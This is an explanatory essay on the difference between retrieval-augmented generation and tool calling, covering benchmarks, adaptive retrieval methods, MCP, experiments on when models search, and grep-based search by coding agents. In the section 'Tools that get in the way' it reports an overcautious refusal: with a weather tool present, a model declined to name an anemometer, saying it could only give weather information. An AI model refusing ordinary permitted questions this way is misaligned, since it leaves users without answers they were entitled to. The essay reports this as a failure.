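CURE-Bench was a 2025 competition for systems that answer questions about treatment, with 459 practice questions and two test sets of 2,097 and 2,491 questions. Cofala and colleagues entered it with a modified TxAgent. Because wrong tools often led to wrong answers, they began with the step that ranks tool descriptions. They kept the rest of TxAgent unchanged and replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter ranker with BM25 and with several general dense retrievers.

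BM25 performed poorly on ToolUniverse because it needs matching words, and no tool description there is longer than two sentences. On ToolRet, where descriptions average about 175 tokens, it beat several dense retrievers. The general dense retrievers performed about equally well on ToolUniverse, and TxAgent's own ranker beat them all. Gao and colleagues had trained that ranker on medical questions labelled with the correct tools, which the other retrievers didn't have. Shi and colleagues likewise found on ToolRet that training on examples of tool choice helps a retriever considerably.

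Cofala and colleagues found that even with a good shortlist, the main model sometimes chose the wrong tool when a better one was listed, repeated calls in which it had misnamed an argument, and made calls that returned nothing useful.

Cofala and colleagues got their best results by adding a tool for DailyMed, a database that returns a drug's complete label in one call. TxAgent's existing tools each return a small piece of the label, which keeps the context short but means that a broad question takes many calls. The new tool's one-sentence description was enough for the ranker to find it. Returning the complete label makes the context longer and gives the model more irrelevant text to read. In effect, the change made TxAgent's tool calls more like RAG, since a call to the new tool fetches a whole document for the model to search through.

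Adding tools doesn't always help. Gao and colleagues found that TxAgent improved as they gave it more of its 211 tools. But in *CureAgent*, Xie and Zhang (2025) moved it to a newer version of ToolUniverse with more than 600 tools, and its accuracy on the practice questions fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. TxAgent had been trained on the original catalogue, so the test doesn't show whether accuracy fell because there were more tools or because the new ones were unfamiliar.

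Xie and Zhang also examined 73 questions that TxAgent got wrong. They attributed about 66% of the errors to failures of reasoning or retrieval, and in most of those TxAgent had found enough evidence but not used it. On the larger test set, TxAgent alone scored 69.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable general model, scored 63.1% with no tools. When TxAgent gathered the evidence and Gemini wrote the answer, the score was 74.7%. Gemini with only ordinary web search scored 69.6%, about the same as TxAgent with all its tools. Gemini had the advantage of reasoning better, but the result still suggests that one general search tool can do much of what 200 narrow ones do.

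Cofala and colleagues used another method to separate finding evidence from using it. They saved the text that TxAgent's tools had returned in one run, cleaned it up, and gave it to a range of other models, followed by the question. They also reordered the multiple-choice options to check that the models weren't relying on their position, and this usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Every model did worse without the text. With it, only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models beat TxAgent. The ordinary Llama 3.1 did worse than TxAgent, a further-trained version of the same model, so TxAgent's training had taught it, among other things, how to use what its tools returned. Two small models, with about 4 billion parameters each, also did well with the text.

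TxAgent got that text by calling tools, while the other models received it as passages that software had placed in front of a question, as in a fixed RAG pipeline. The words were the same, and the only difference was whether the model had any part in fetching them.

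## The view that the difference lies in who decides when to look

On this view, the two methods differ in who decides when to look something up. In RAG, a developer decides in advance, for example by having the shop's software search its returns policy for every message. In tool calling, the model decides while answering, so it can search the policy only when a question seems to need it. It doesn't matter whether the program behind the lookup searches documents or multiplies numbers.

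*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes the two by timing. With tools, the model can call external functions while it generates text, whereas in RAG the texts are in place before generation starts. The textbook shows how each method would answer where the 2028 Olympics will be held. For RAG, it enters the question into a search engine and copies the results into the prompt. For tool use, the model itself writes a request to search the web for "2028 Olympics" partway through its answer. Both methods could use the same search engine and get the same pages. The textbook adds that the two are similar from the model's side, since either way it receives the context it needs before giving a final answer.

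Surveys from 2026 put more emphasis on control. In a survey of models that reason and act, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast pipelines that retrieve once, before generation, with agents that control when, what and how to retrieve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ordinary RAG systems as often passive because they follow a predefined pipeline. According to *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (2026), intermediate results guide what happens next in an agentic system.

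Timing and control often go together, but timing alone is a poor test. Jiang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) that RETRO, a 2022 model that reads retrieved text through special attention layers, fetches new text every few tokens. Those lookups happen during generation, but on a schedule the developers set. By the textbook's test, RETRO would resemble tool use, even though the model never requests a lookup.

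Control over when to search is also a matter of degree. Adaptive retrieval falls between a fixed pipeline and a model that runs its own searches, using a signal to determine whether and how often to search. Most early methods took that signal from something other than the model's own decision.

### Rules that trigger a search

One possible signal for when to retrieve is how well known the subject of a question is. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, an open model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the strongest GPT-3 model they tested got 19%. Retrieval helped most on such questions,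 but for 10% of all the questions, GPT-3 was right on its own and wrong after reading a retrieved passage, usually because the passage didn't contain the answer.

Their rule therefore searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of question, such as those about directors or birthplaces, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on a development set. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 searched for only 40% of questions, while small models searched for nearly all. The rule works only if the question has one recognisable subject with a public popularity count. The shop's returns policy has no such count, so the shop would need another signal.

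FLARE, a method from Jiang and colleagues, uses the model's own token probabilities to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence without retrieved text. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise it runs a search, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The software never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1.

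FLARE also uses the draft as the query, since it shows what the model was about to write. But if the draft contains a wrong guess, such as "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", searching with it may return pages about the wrong university. To avoid this, FLARE can remove the least likely tokens before searching, or have another model turn the doubtful words into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two fixes worked about equally well.

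One of the worked examples in FLARE's prompts asks when the director of the film *Hypocrite* died. Answering takes two steps, because nobody can look up the date without the director's name. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used for such questions, FLARE might proceed as follows (the wrong date and the probability are invented):

1. The software searches Wikipedia with the question itself and gives the model two passages. The model writes, "The film Hypocrite was directed by Miguel Morayta."
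2. The model drafts the next sentence without passages: "Miguel Morayta died on 4 May 1998." Part of the date has a probability of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.8.
3. The software removes the tokens with probabilities under 0.4 and searches with what is left, "Miguel Morayta died on".
4. The model rewrites the sentence using the new passages: "Miguel Morayta died on 19 June 2013."
5. The model drafts "So the answer is 19 June 2013." Every token is likely, because the date is already in the text, so the software keeps the sentence and the answer ends.

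Step 2 is the weak point. If the model had given the wrong date a probability of 0.9, the software would have accepted it without searching. Jiang and colleagues assume that low probability usually indicates missing knowledge, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model can also be confident and wrong. Searching too often also lowered accuracy on a set of yes/no common-sense questions, where it fell once FLARE searched for more than half of its sentences.

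Two other methods of the same period trained a model to make the decision. Adaptive-RAG, which Jeong and colleagues published in 2024, uses a small classifier to predict how hard each question is, then answers with no search, one search or several rounds of searching. To get training labels, Jeong and colleagues tried all three procedures on sample questions and recorded the simplest one that gave the right answer. A customer's "thank you" would need no search, and a question about the returns deadline would need one. But the classifier decides before any search is run, so a question assigned one search gets only one, even if that search finds nothing useful.

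Asai and colleagues (2023) moved the decision about when to search into the answering model. They trained their system, Self-RAG, to write special tokens alongside its ordinary text. One kind signals that a search is needed. Others record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the answer is. Software reads these tokens and runs the searches. The model can trigger a search, but it doesn't write the query, which the software takes from the question and the text so far.

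### From thresholds to trained searchers

These methods date from a time when models were bad at running their own searches. Jiang and colleagues also tried letting GPT-3.5 decide when to search, by showing it examples of answers with search requests written into them. The model searched too rarely, so they raised the probability of the opening bracket that begins a request. It could also search too often, which disrupted the answer, so they blocked that bracket for a few tokens after each search. Even with both changes, the model answered 42.4% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 51.0% when the probability threshold triggered the searches.

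Reinforcement learning changed this in 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (2025) applied it to models that write searches while reasoning, and reported large gains over RAG systems built on the same models. *ReSearch* (2025) took a similar approach, without giving the model examples of good reasoning to imitate. A model rewarded for correct answers can learn when to search and what to search for, even though nobody has labelled individual searches as good or bad.

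*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop, which handles the *Hypocrite* question differently from FLARE. The model reasons that it first needs the director's name. It writes a query, perhaps "director of the film Hypocrite", between a marker that opens a search and one that closes it. Software pauses the model, runs the query, and inserts the passages it finds between another pair of markers. The model reads that the director was Miguel Morayta, reasons that the date is still missing, and searches for "Miguel Morayta date of death". After reading the date, it answers 19 June 2013 and stops.

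The model could have stopped after one search if the first passages had included the date. If they had been about a different film with the same title, it could have reworded its query and tried again. FLARE has no step for retrying a search, because it searches once for a doubtful sentence, rewrites the sentence and continues to the next one.

*Agentic-R* is mainly about improving the retriever in this loop. A passage can be relevant to a query and still mislead the model's later reasoning. For each query the model wrote in training, Liu, Ma and colleagues therefore took 20 candidate passages and had the model finish the question with each one. A passage counted as a good example only if it led to the right final answer and a second model scored it at least 60 out of 100 for relevance. After training the retriever on these examples, they retrained the searching model with the better retriever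 and repeated the cycle. Lewis and colleagues had also used final answers to train a retriever in 2020, but their system searched with the user's question, whereas this one learns from queries the model writes.

By 2026, general models were good enough at using tools that a developer could give them a search tool without training them specially to use it. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave ordinary commercial models tools for finding exact keywords, searching by meaning, and opening a complete passage of about 1,000 tokens. The two search tools return only short excerpts, so the model chooses which passages to read in full. This is agentic retrieval, in which the model itself calls the search, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

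Fixed retrieval is still used. *Evolve* (2026), a system for small language models, deliberately completes retrieval before generation begins and has the model write the answer in one pass.

### How much control is enough?

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define agentic RAG by its control policy and not by the presence of a retriever. In their formal model, the system keeps a working memory that starts with the user's question. At each step the language model picks an action given what is in memory: retrieve with a new query, reason, call another tool, or stop. The software adds the outcome to memory, and the cycle continues until the model stops or reaches a set limit. The best policy is the one with the highest average value of

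R − λ × (C1 + C2 + … + CT)

Here R is the quality of the final answer, C1 to CT are the costs of the steps in time, tokens or fees, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and another search costs 0.05 after multiplying by λ. The search is then worth running only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. The developer of a fixed pipeline makes this judgement once for all questions, while in agentic retrieval the model makes it each time. The reward in *Agentic-R* has no cost term and depends only on whether the answer exactly matches the reference, so training doesn't directly discourage unnecessary searches.

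Researchers disagree about which systems qualify. Du and colleagues require that the model can choose its own strategy, run as many rounds as it needs, and mix tool calls with reasoning. They class FLARE and Self-RAG as workflows because developers fixed the procedure when they designed the system, but Liu, Wei and colleagues list Self-RAG among agentic search systems. Mishra and colleagues exclude methods like FLARE, partly because they say these methods only accumulate retrieved text. FLARE actually discards earlier passages at each new search. Their other reason is sounder, since FLARE can't reject a poor result and try a different query.

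Much of the disagreement comes from treating control as a single thing. Starting a search and writing its query are separate decisions, and the methods divide them differently:

| Method | What triggers a search | Where the query comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Every message | The user's question |
| Popularity rule | Few page views for the subject | The user's question |
| FLARE | An unlikely token in a drafted sentence | The draft, without its unlikely tokens |
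| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier's label for the question | The question, then the model's reasoning if there are several rounds |
| Self-RAG | A special token the model writes | The question and the text so far |
| Search-trained model | A search request the model writes | The model |

Even in the last row, where the model decides when to search, the developer still controls much of that decision. *Agentic-R* allows at most five searches, with three passages each. The prompt in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), a comparison of the gains and costs of different RAG designs, permits only two actions, retrieving and answering. The prompt also instructs the model to answer as soon as it sees relevant documents, and shows how many steps are left.

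The large providers also let developers force a model to call a particular tool. The shop could use this setting to make the model search the policy before every reply. The search would still be a tool call under Wang and colleagues' definition, because the model would write the call, including the query. But the developer would have decided when to look, so on the present view it would be RAG.

### Resources and tools in the Model Context Protocol

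The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three categories by who controls their use. The model decides when to call a tool, and the application decides when to attach a resource, such as a file, to the conversation. The user chooses prompts, which are templates.

The shop could publish its returns policy as either a resource or a tool. As a resource, the policy would enter the conversation when the shop's application attached it, perhaps whenever a customer opened the returns page. As a tool, it would be a search function, and the model would receive the 15% fee only by calling it. The text of the policy would be the same in both cases, so MCP's categories don't separate documents from computation.

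The categories describe who is meant to be in control, but they can't guarantee it. A developer could write a tool that opens resources, letting the model choose which to read. An application could also run a tool itself at the start of every conversation, without a request from the model.

### The same lookup under either kind of control

If control were the difference between RAG and tool calling, then retrieval would go with fixed rules and other programs with the model's choices. The refund case shows that the two vary separately:

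| | A developer's rule starts it | The model starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the returns policy | Software searches the policy for every message | The model writes a search when a question depends on the policy |
| Calculating the refund | Software works out the amount whenever a customer asks to return an order | The model writes out the sum and calls a calculator |

All four designs would work. People usually call the top-left one RAG and the bottom-right one tool calling. These two differ both in what the program does and in who starts it, so anyone who compares only them can easily take either difference for the essential one. The top-right design, agentic retrieval, goes by both names because it matches RAG in what the program does and tool calling in who starts it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes RAG as "a prime example" of tool use because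 in its version of RAG the model writes the search queries.

The bottom-left design is ordinary programming, so it rarely gets a name. The software would calculate the refund before the model starts and put 265.88 euros in the prompt. In the textbook's calculator example, the model instead writes 10 × 4 × 2 to find the volume of a swimming pool, and a program replaces the expression with 80. Multiplication doesn't require that arrangement, and a shop that handles thousands of refunds might prefer to have software calculate each one by a fixed rule, so that the model could never leave out the fee.

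Deciding when to look is also much the same problem in both rows. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) treats RAG as one external tool among others and tries to detect from the model's internal state whether it needs help from any of them. An overconfident model may skip the policy search, and it may also do the multiplication without calling a tool.

Who decides when to look is therefore a real difference between designs, but it doesn't separate retrieval from tool calling. It mostly affects how a system fails. When a rule starts the lookup, the typical failure is a lookup that doesn't fit the question. If the customer wants to return only one of the two items in her order, the shop's rule will calculate a refund for both, and the prompt will contain the wrong amount for her. When the model starts the lookup, it can adapt the lookup to her request,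 but it may also fail to look anything up.

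## Does it help to let the model decide when to retrieve or call a tool?

Letting the model decide when to search and what to search for requires running it at least once more. This is worthwhile only if the answers improve or the model avoids enough needless lookups. Several experiments from 2026 compared systems that let the model make these decisions with systems that don't, using the same questions.

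### A fixed pipeline and a model that can only search or answer

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues compared three systems in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*. The first was a basic pipeline that ran a search for every question. The second added a router to decide whether to search, a step that rewrote the query, and a reranker, a separate model that reorders the documents found. The third was an agent, a model that could only search or answer. The questions came from Natural Questions, a finance collection called FiQA, a forum about English grammar, and FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia.

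The tests of the decision to search covered every dataset except Natural Questions, which spans all subjects and so has no off-topic questions. Each test used 500 requests. Half were on topic and should have triggered a search, and half were off-topic requests written by GPT-4o. The router compared each request with labelled examples that a developer had to supply. The agent had no examples and still did better on finance (an F1 score of 98.8 against 95.7) and grammar (99.8 against 96.6), but it did much worse on FEVER (64.6 against 87.9).

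The agent's recall on FEVER was 49.3%, and Ferrazzi and colleagues explain this by saying that it often searched when it should not have. Their own table shows the opposite mistake. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 64.6 × 49.3 / (98.6 − 64.6) ≈ 93.7

Precision near 94% means the agent rarely searched needlessly. It searched for about 8 of the 250 off-topic requests and about 123 of the 250 claims, so it skipped about 127 lookups that the test counted as necessary.

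Some of those lookups may not have mattered. The test labels a request by its topic, regardless of what the model already knows, so it counts a miss when an agent correctly recalls that a claim is false and answers without searching. Ferrazzi and colleagues scored only the decision to search, so the result doesn't show how many of the 127 claims the agent would have judged wrongly.

### Wording the query and choosing the documents

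The agent did best at wording queries. It could write its own, while the fuller pipeline always replaced the user's question with a short invented passage that answers it, because such a passage resembles the documents more than a question does. The measure was again nDCG@10, which gives each relevant document in the top ten a credit of 1 / log2(1 + rank) and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking. On a 100-point scale, a question with one relevant document scores 100 if that document comes first and 50 if it comes third.

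| Questions | User's own words | Pipeline's rewriting | Agent's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Finance | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Grammar forum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Average | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |

Most of the agent's lead over the pipeline comes from Natural Questions. On finance and grammar, searching with the user's own words worked better than either kind of rewriting. The agent's choices were also limited, because its prompt told it always to write a passage when it searched, though it didn't always do so. For example, when asked where to park a rainy-day fund, it searched for "Best places to keep emergency fund for safety and liquidity".

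The agent did worst at choosing among documents. On the finance and grammar questions, the pipeline with rewriting and a reranker scored 49.5, the basic pipeline 45.5 and the agent 43.9. The agent could have searched again to improve a poor set of documents, but it did so for only 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents stayed the same. These results are weak evidence about whether to let the model control retrieval, because the agent's search tool had no reranker. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend adding one.

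A judge model also marked the final answers to the finance questions. With the three larger Qwen3 models tested, the pipeline's answers were right more often than the agent's, by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points. With the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the agent was right 58.4% of the time and the pipeline 51.4%. On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.

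### Need, utility and affordability

To find out whether a skipped lookup mattered, researchers need the model's answers both with and without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues collected both in *To Call or Not to Call*. Each model did every task without the tool, then with the tool on every question, and then with the choice left to the model. From the first two runs they defined:

need(x) = 1 if s0(x) < q, otherwise 0

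utility(x) = s1(x) − s0(x)

Here s0(x) is the model's score on question x without the tool and s1(x) its score with the tool, both between 0 and 1. The threshold q is the lowest acceptable score, which was 0.9 on the open-ended tasks. Affordability concerns a limited budget, where a system that can make only K calls gains most by using them on the K questions with the largest positive utility. If each call has a price instead, a call is worth making only if its utility exceeds that price.

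Suppose the shop's model gets three questions and can make only one call (the scores are invented). When asked for the euro's currency code, it scores 1 unaided, so no tool can improve its answer. When asked what a refund comes to in euros, it scores 0 without the exchange rate and 1 with it, so the call's utility is 1. When asked about a holiday closure that none of the shop's documents mentions, it scores 0 with or without a search. The model needs help with the closure question, but a search there has no utility, so it should use its call on the refund question.

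Wu and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and GPT-5.5. Three of their tasks offered web search and three offered a calculator. In the entity task, the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o splits the paragraph into separate claims and checks them on the web, and the score is the share that are correct. Four of the seven models scored as follows:

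| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's choice (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |

None of the seven models scored higher on this task by choosing when to search than by always searching. Across all seven models and six tasks, letting the model choose beat the better of the two fixed rules (always search or never search) in only 3 of 42 cases, twice by 0.01 and once by 0.04. Choosing did sometimes avoid the lower score of a bad rule. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search, 0.57 when it had to search every time, and 0.66 when it could choose. It chose to search for about half the questions.

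On the entity task, GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 items, and searching improved 44% of those answers. It had already answered the other 150 well, and searching made 32% of those answers worse. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the colour, and every claim was correct. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, wrote about the club instead, and scored 0.58.

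The models were also bad at judging whether they needed help. When Wu and colleagues asked them whether they needed help with a question, their answers changed with the wording, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help. Giving the models a budget didn't fix this. When the prompt stated the price of a call and how many calls were left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still overspent. When they had to work out the remaining number themselves, all of them failed to control how many calls they made.

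### Why the hindsight score is too high a target

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, and the best choices would have given 0.94. The 0.94 comes from keeping the higher of the two scores for each question, but a model has to choose before it sees either. If scores vary by chance, no model can reach 0.94 by choosing in advance.

Suppose that GPT-5.5's answer to every question scores 1.0 half the time and 0.7 the other half, whether or not it searches. Both rules then average 0.85, and so does any mixture of them. The higher of two scores, however, is 0.7 only when both are 0.7, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average in hindsight is

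0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.925

In this invented case there is nothing to gain from choosing well, yet the hindsight figure suggests a large missed opportunity. For any two uncertain scores A and B, with E standing for the average over many runs,

max(E[A], E[B]) ≤ E[max(A, B)]

The left side is the most someone can expect if they must pick one option in advance, and the right side is the result of the hindsight calculation. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves a general form of this, in which the chooser may use any information available beforehand.

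Wu and colleagues describe their optimum as an upper bound that no real system could follow. They ran GPT-5.5 at temperature 1, where its answers vary from run to run, so some of its gap is probably due to chance. They ran the open models at temperature 0, which removes most of that variation, though GPT-4o's marking can still vary. Chance may also have inflated the figures for GPT-OSS-120B. An answer that scored high by luck without search will tend to score lower on any second attempt, so searching may not have caused all of the 32% that got worse.

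Research on routing, the choice of which model should answer a question, gives some idea of how large the error can be. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) explains that the comparison is harmless if each score is a fixed property of the question and the model, but not if the answers are random. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) computed the hindsight score of one pair of models from a single answer per model and question. The result ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending only on which recorded answer it used. The paper estimates that picking the better model for each problem in advance could have gained about 0.6 points on that pair.

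The usual correction is to answer each question many times, use half the answers to make the choice, and use the other half to score it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applied this to choosing how many answers to sample before a majority vote, and the hindsight score fell by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another. The same method would work for tools but would require many more searches.

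### Tools that get in the way

Just having a tool's description in the prompt can change a model's answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory and asked each one with and without a related tool that couldn't help answer it. For example, they asked for the euro's currency code with a currency converter available. Together, six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

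Needless calls weren't the main cause of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% but called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's description as a limit on what it could discuss. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were hardly affected.

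A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but it also made models use tools less when they needed them. Another remedy is to remove the tool's description from the prompt after a model declines to use the tool. Wu and colleagues did this in their experiment, so this kind of failure could not have affected their results.

Other models call tools too often. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models averaged 0.93 tool calls on simple questions and only 0.05 to 0.15 more on complex ones. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search made answers to answerable questions more accurate but made models worse at declining questions that have no answer. The problem was greater in models trained to reason at length, and it grew over a conversation.

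### Reading the need for a tool inside the model

A model's hidden states may indicate whether it needs a tool more accurately than its own decisions about calling one. Hidden states are the numbers the network computes as it reads a question and uses to predict the next token. Researchers can train a small separate program to predict from these numbers whether the model will fail without a tool.

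Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a model needed the tool, using the hidden state from the model's final layer at the last token of the question. The labels came from the runs without tools, and they tested the predictions on questions left out of training. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a question that needs the tool gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the three search tasks, the models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.88.

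On the entity task, letting this predictor decide raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76. But it also raised the share of questions searched from 30% to 72%, and always searching scored 0.76 too. In a better test, which limited searches to 40% of the questions, the predictor raised one Qwen3 model's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. Even that test gave the predictor an advantage, because it ranked all the questions before any search, while the model's own choices to search were counted in order until the limit was reached. A system that answers questions as they arrive, such as a shop's customer service, can't rank them all in advance.

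They also trained predictors of utility, which worked less well. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it. Adding a description of the tool to the input didn't reliably help.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal on purpose-built tasks. These range from questions most models can answer unaided, such as the capital of France, to questions about invented entities that no model could know. Others require calculation or tracing a program. By default, the models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

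Asking the models to use tools sparingly cut useful calls along with useless ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. A simple linear classifier applied to the hidden states before the model wrote anything was much better at predicting when a tool was needed. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 on all six models, including two Llama models that nearly stopped calling tools when told to reason first about whether they needed one.

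To use the signal, Sun and colleagues have software write the start of the model's reply. If the classifier's score is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and otherwise "I need to use a tool for this question". The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect on accuracy varied widely, from a loss of about 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

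The paper's title overstates its evidence. The classifier may partly be detecting surface signs of difficulty, such as the large numbers in a trillion-scale multiplication. Sun and colleagues trained a second classifier only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and at a similar number of calls it reached 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

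The signal was also weaker on ordinary question sets, where the classifier trained on their own tasks had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. On HotpotQA, whose questions take two steps, Qwen3-4B made half as many searches and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, it made 6% fewer searches and its accuracy fell by almost 3 points. For each set, they reported the threshold that did best on the test questions, which makes the method look better than it is, as a hindsight score does. They chose the comparison prompts the same way.

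### How much depends on who decides

In these experiments, moving control of retrieval from the developer to the model usually mattered less than other changes to the system, which suggests that control is not the main difference between RAG and tool calling. GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 on the entity task when it always had to search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Access to a search engine doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score on the short factual questions from 0.38 to 0.76, and the score was the same whether the developer required the search or the model chose it. A reranker improved the choice of documents more than letting the model search again did, and a reranker works the same way whoever started the search.

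How much it helps to let the model decide depends on the decision. Models were good at wording queries for varied questions and at spotting off-topic requests in a narrow field. They were unreliable at judging whether they needed help, and they seldom searched again for better documents. Ferrazzi and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two designs, so that the model routes requests and words queries while a reranker sorts the results. The most recent model in the experiments by Ferrazzi, Wu, Paturi and Sun is GPT-5.5, and newer models may be better at judging when they need help.

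The classifiers, like other forms of adaptive retrieval, fall between a developer's rule and the model's free choice. A developer trains the classifier and sets its threshold, but the classifier uses the model's hidden states as input, and the model can override the sentence that the software writes for it.

Whether the shop should let the model decide depends mainly on the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a policy search costs one cent, and when the model decides, it skips the search for one refund question in 100 and then leaves out the 15% fee. If the shop honours the wrong quote, each mistake costs it 51 dollars, or an average of 51 cents per refund question. Forcing a search on every refund question is then clearly worth a cent. Searching for a thank-you message would also cost a cent but never change the reply, so the shop can leave those messages to the model.

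## Does searching a collection of documents need a retriever?

A model can search a folder of documents the way a programmer searches code, using general-purpose tools to find a word across many files, open a file at a given line, or run a short command. This requires no index built beforehand. Every lookup is an ordinary tool call, even though a corpus that stays fixed while the model answers seems suited to RAG. If this works as well as a ranked search, RAG and tool calling can't be distinguished by whether they work with documents or programs.

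### A session without an index

The main tool is usually grep, a command that prints every line containing a given word or pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, call this method direct corpus interaction. They illustrate it with a copy of Wikipedia stored in one large file. The model's first command finds the lines that mention "Spider-Man", keeps those that also contain "title", and prints the first 30. One of those lines has the heading "Spider-Man in film", so the model searches for that exact phrase and gets a passage that lists the names on a James Cameron script.

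For the refund request, a session might go like this (the files are invented):

1. The model lists the shop's folder and sees 40 files, among them returns, shipping and summer-free-returns.
2. It searches every file for "return" and gets matches in 22 of them, which is too many to read.
3. It searches for lines that contain both "return" and "fee". Two files match, one with a 15% fee and one with no fee.
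4. It opens both files around the matching lines. The 30-day limit is just above the 15% fee, and the page about free returns says that the promotion ended in August.
5. It uses the 15% fee.

A top-k lookup would compare the customer's message with every passage once and put the best five in the prompt. The prompt would not include the list of files or the number of matches. If the promotion page came third and the fee came sixth, the prompt would include the promotion page but not the fee, and nothing in it would show that this was the wrong page.

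The customer's Portuguese doesn't hinder the grep session, because the model chooses the search words and can use English ones. But the model has to run again after each of the four commands. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that even an agent that usually searched only once used far more tokens than a fixed pipeline.

### Why coding agents dropped the index

Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used RAG, indexing the code with off-the-shelf embeddings. Boris Cherny, one of its developers, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Claude Code* that this "worked pretty well", but that letting the model use ordinary file-finding and grep commands worked better "by a lot". When the interviewer asked which benchmark showed this, Cherny said it was mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks.

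Cherny's other reasons were practical. Code changes constantly, so an index drifts out of date. If an outside company stores the index, a break-in there also exposes the code. Cherny acknowledged that searching directly takes more time and tokens.

Cline, which makes another coding agent, gives the same reasons and adds that splitting text into passages may separate a function call from the function's definition. If the task is to add error handling to a payment function, an embedding search may return passages that mention payments and errors but miss the team's existing error-handling code. An agent can open the payment function's file, see which files it imports, and read those too. Cline concedes that RAG can save tokens, and that the saving matters for a product that costs $20 a month.

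Exact matching suits code because programmers refer to a function by the same name everywhere. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), a model wrote its own searches for ripgrep, a fast version of grep, to find context for code completion. Its completions got more function and variable names right than those that used vector retrieval (ranking by embeddings), and the average search took under 0.02 seconds. An agent can also search again when a search fails, and according to jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE Bench Agent Lessons from Augment* (2025), this persistence can sometimes make up for a weak search tool. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) advises developers to start with this kind of search and add embeddings only if they need faster results or matches on more varied wording.

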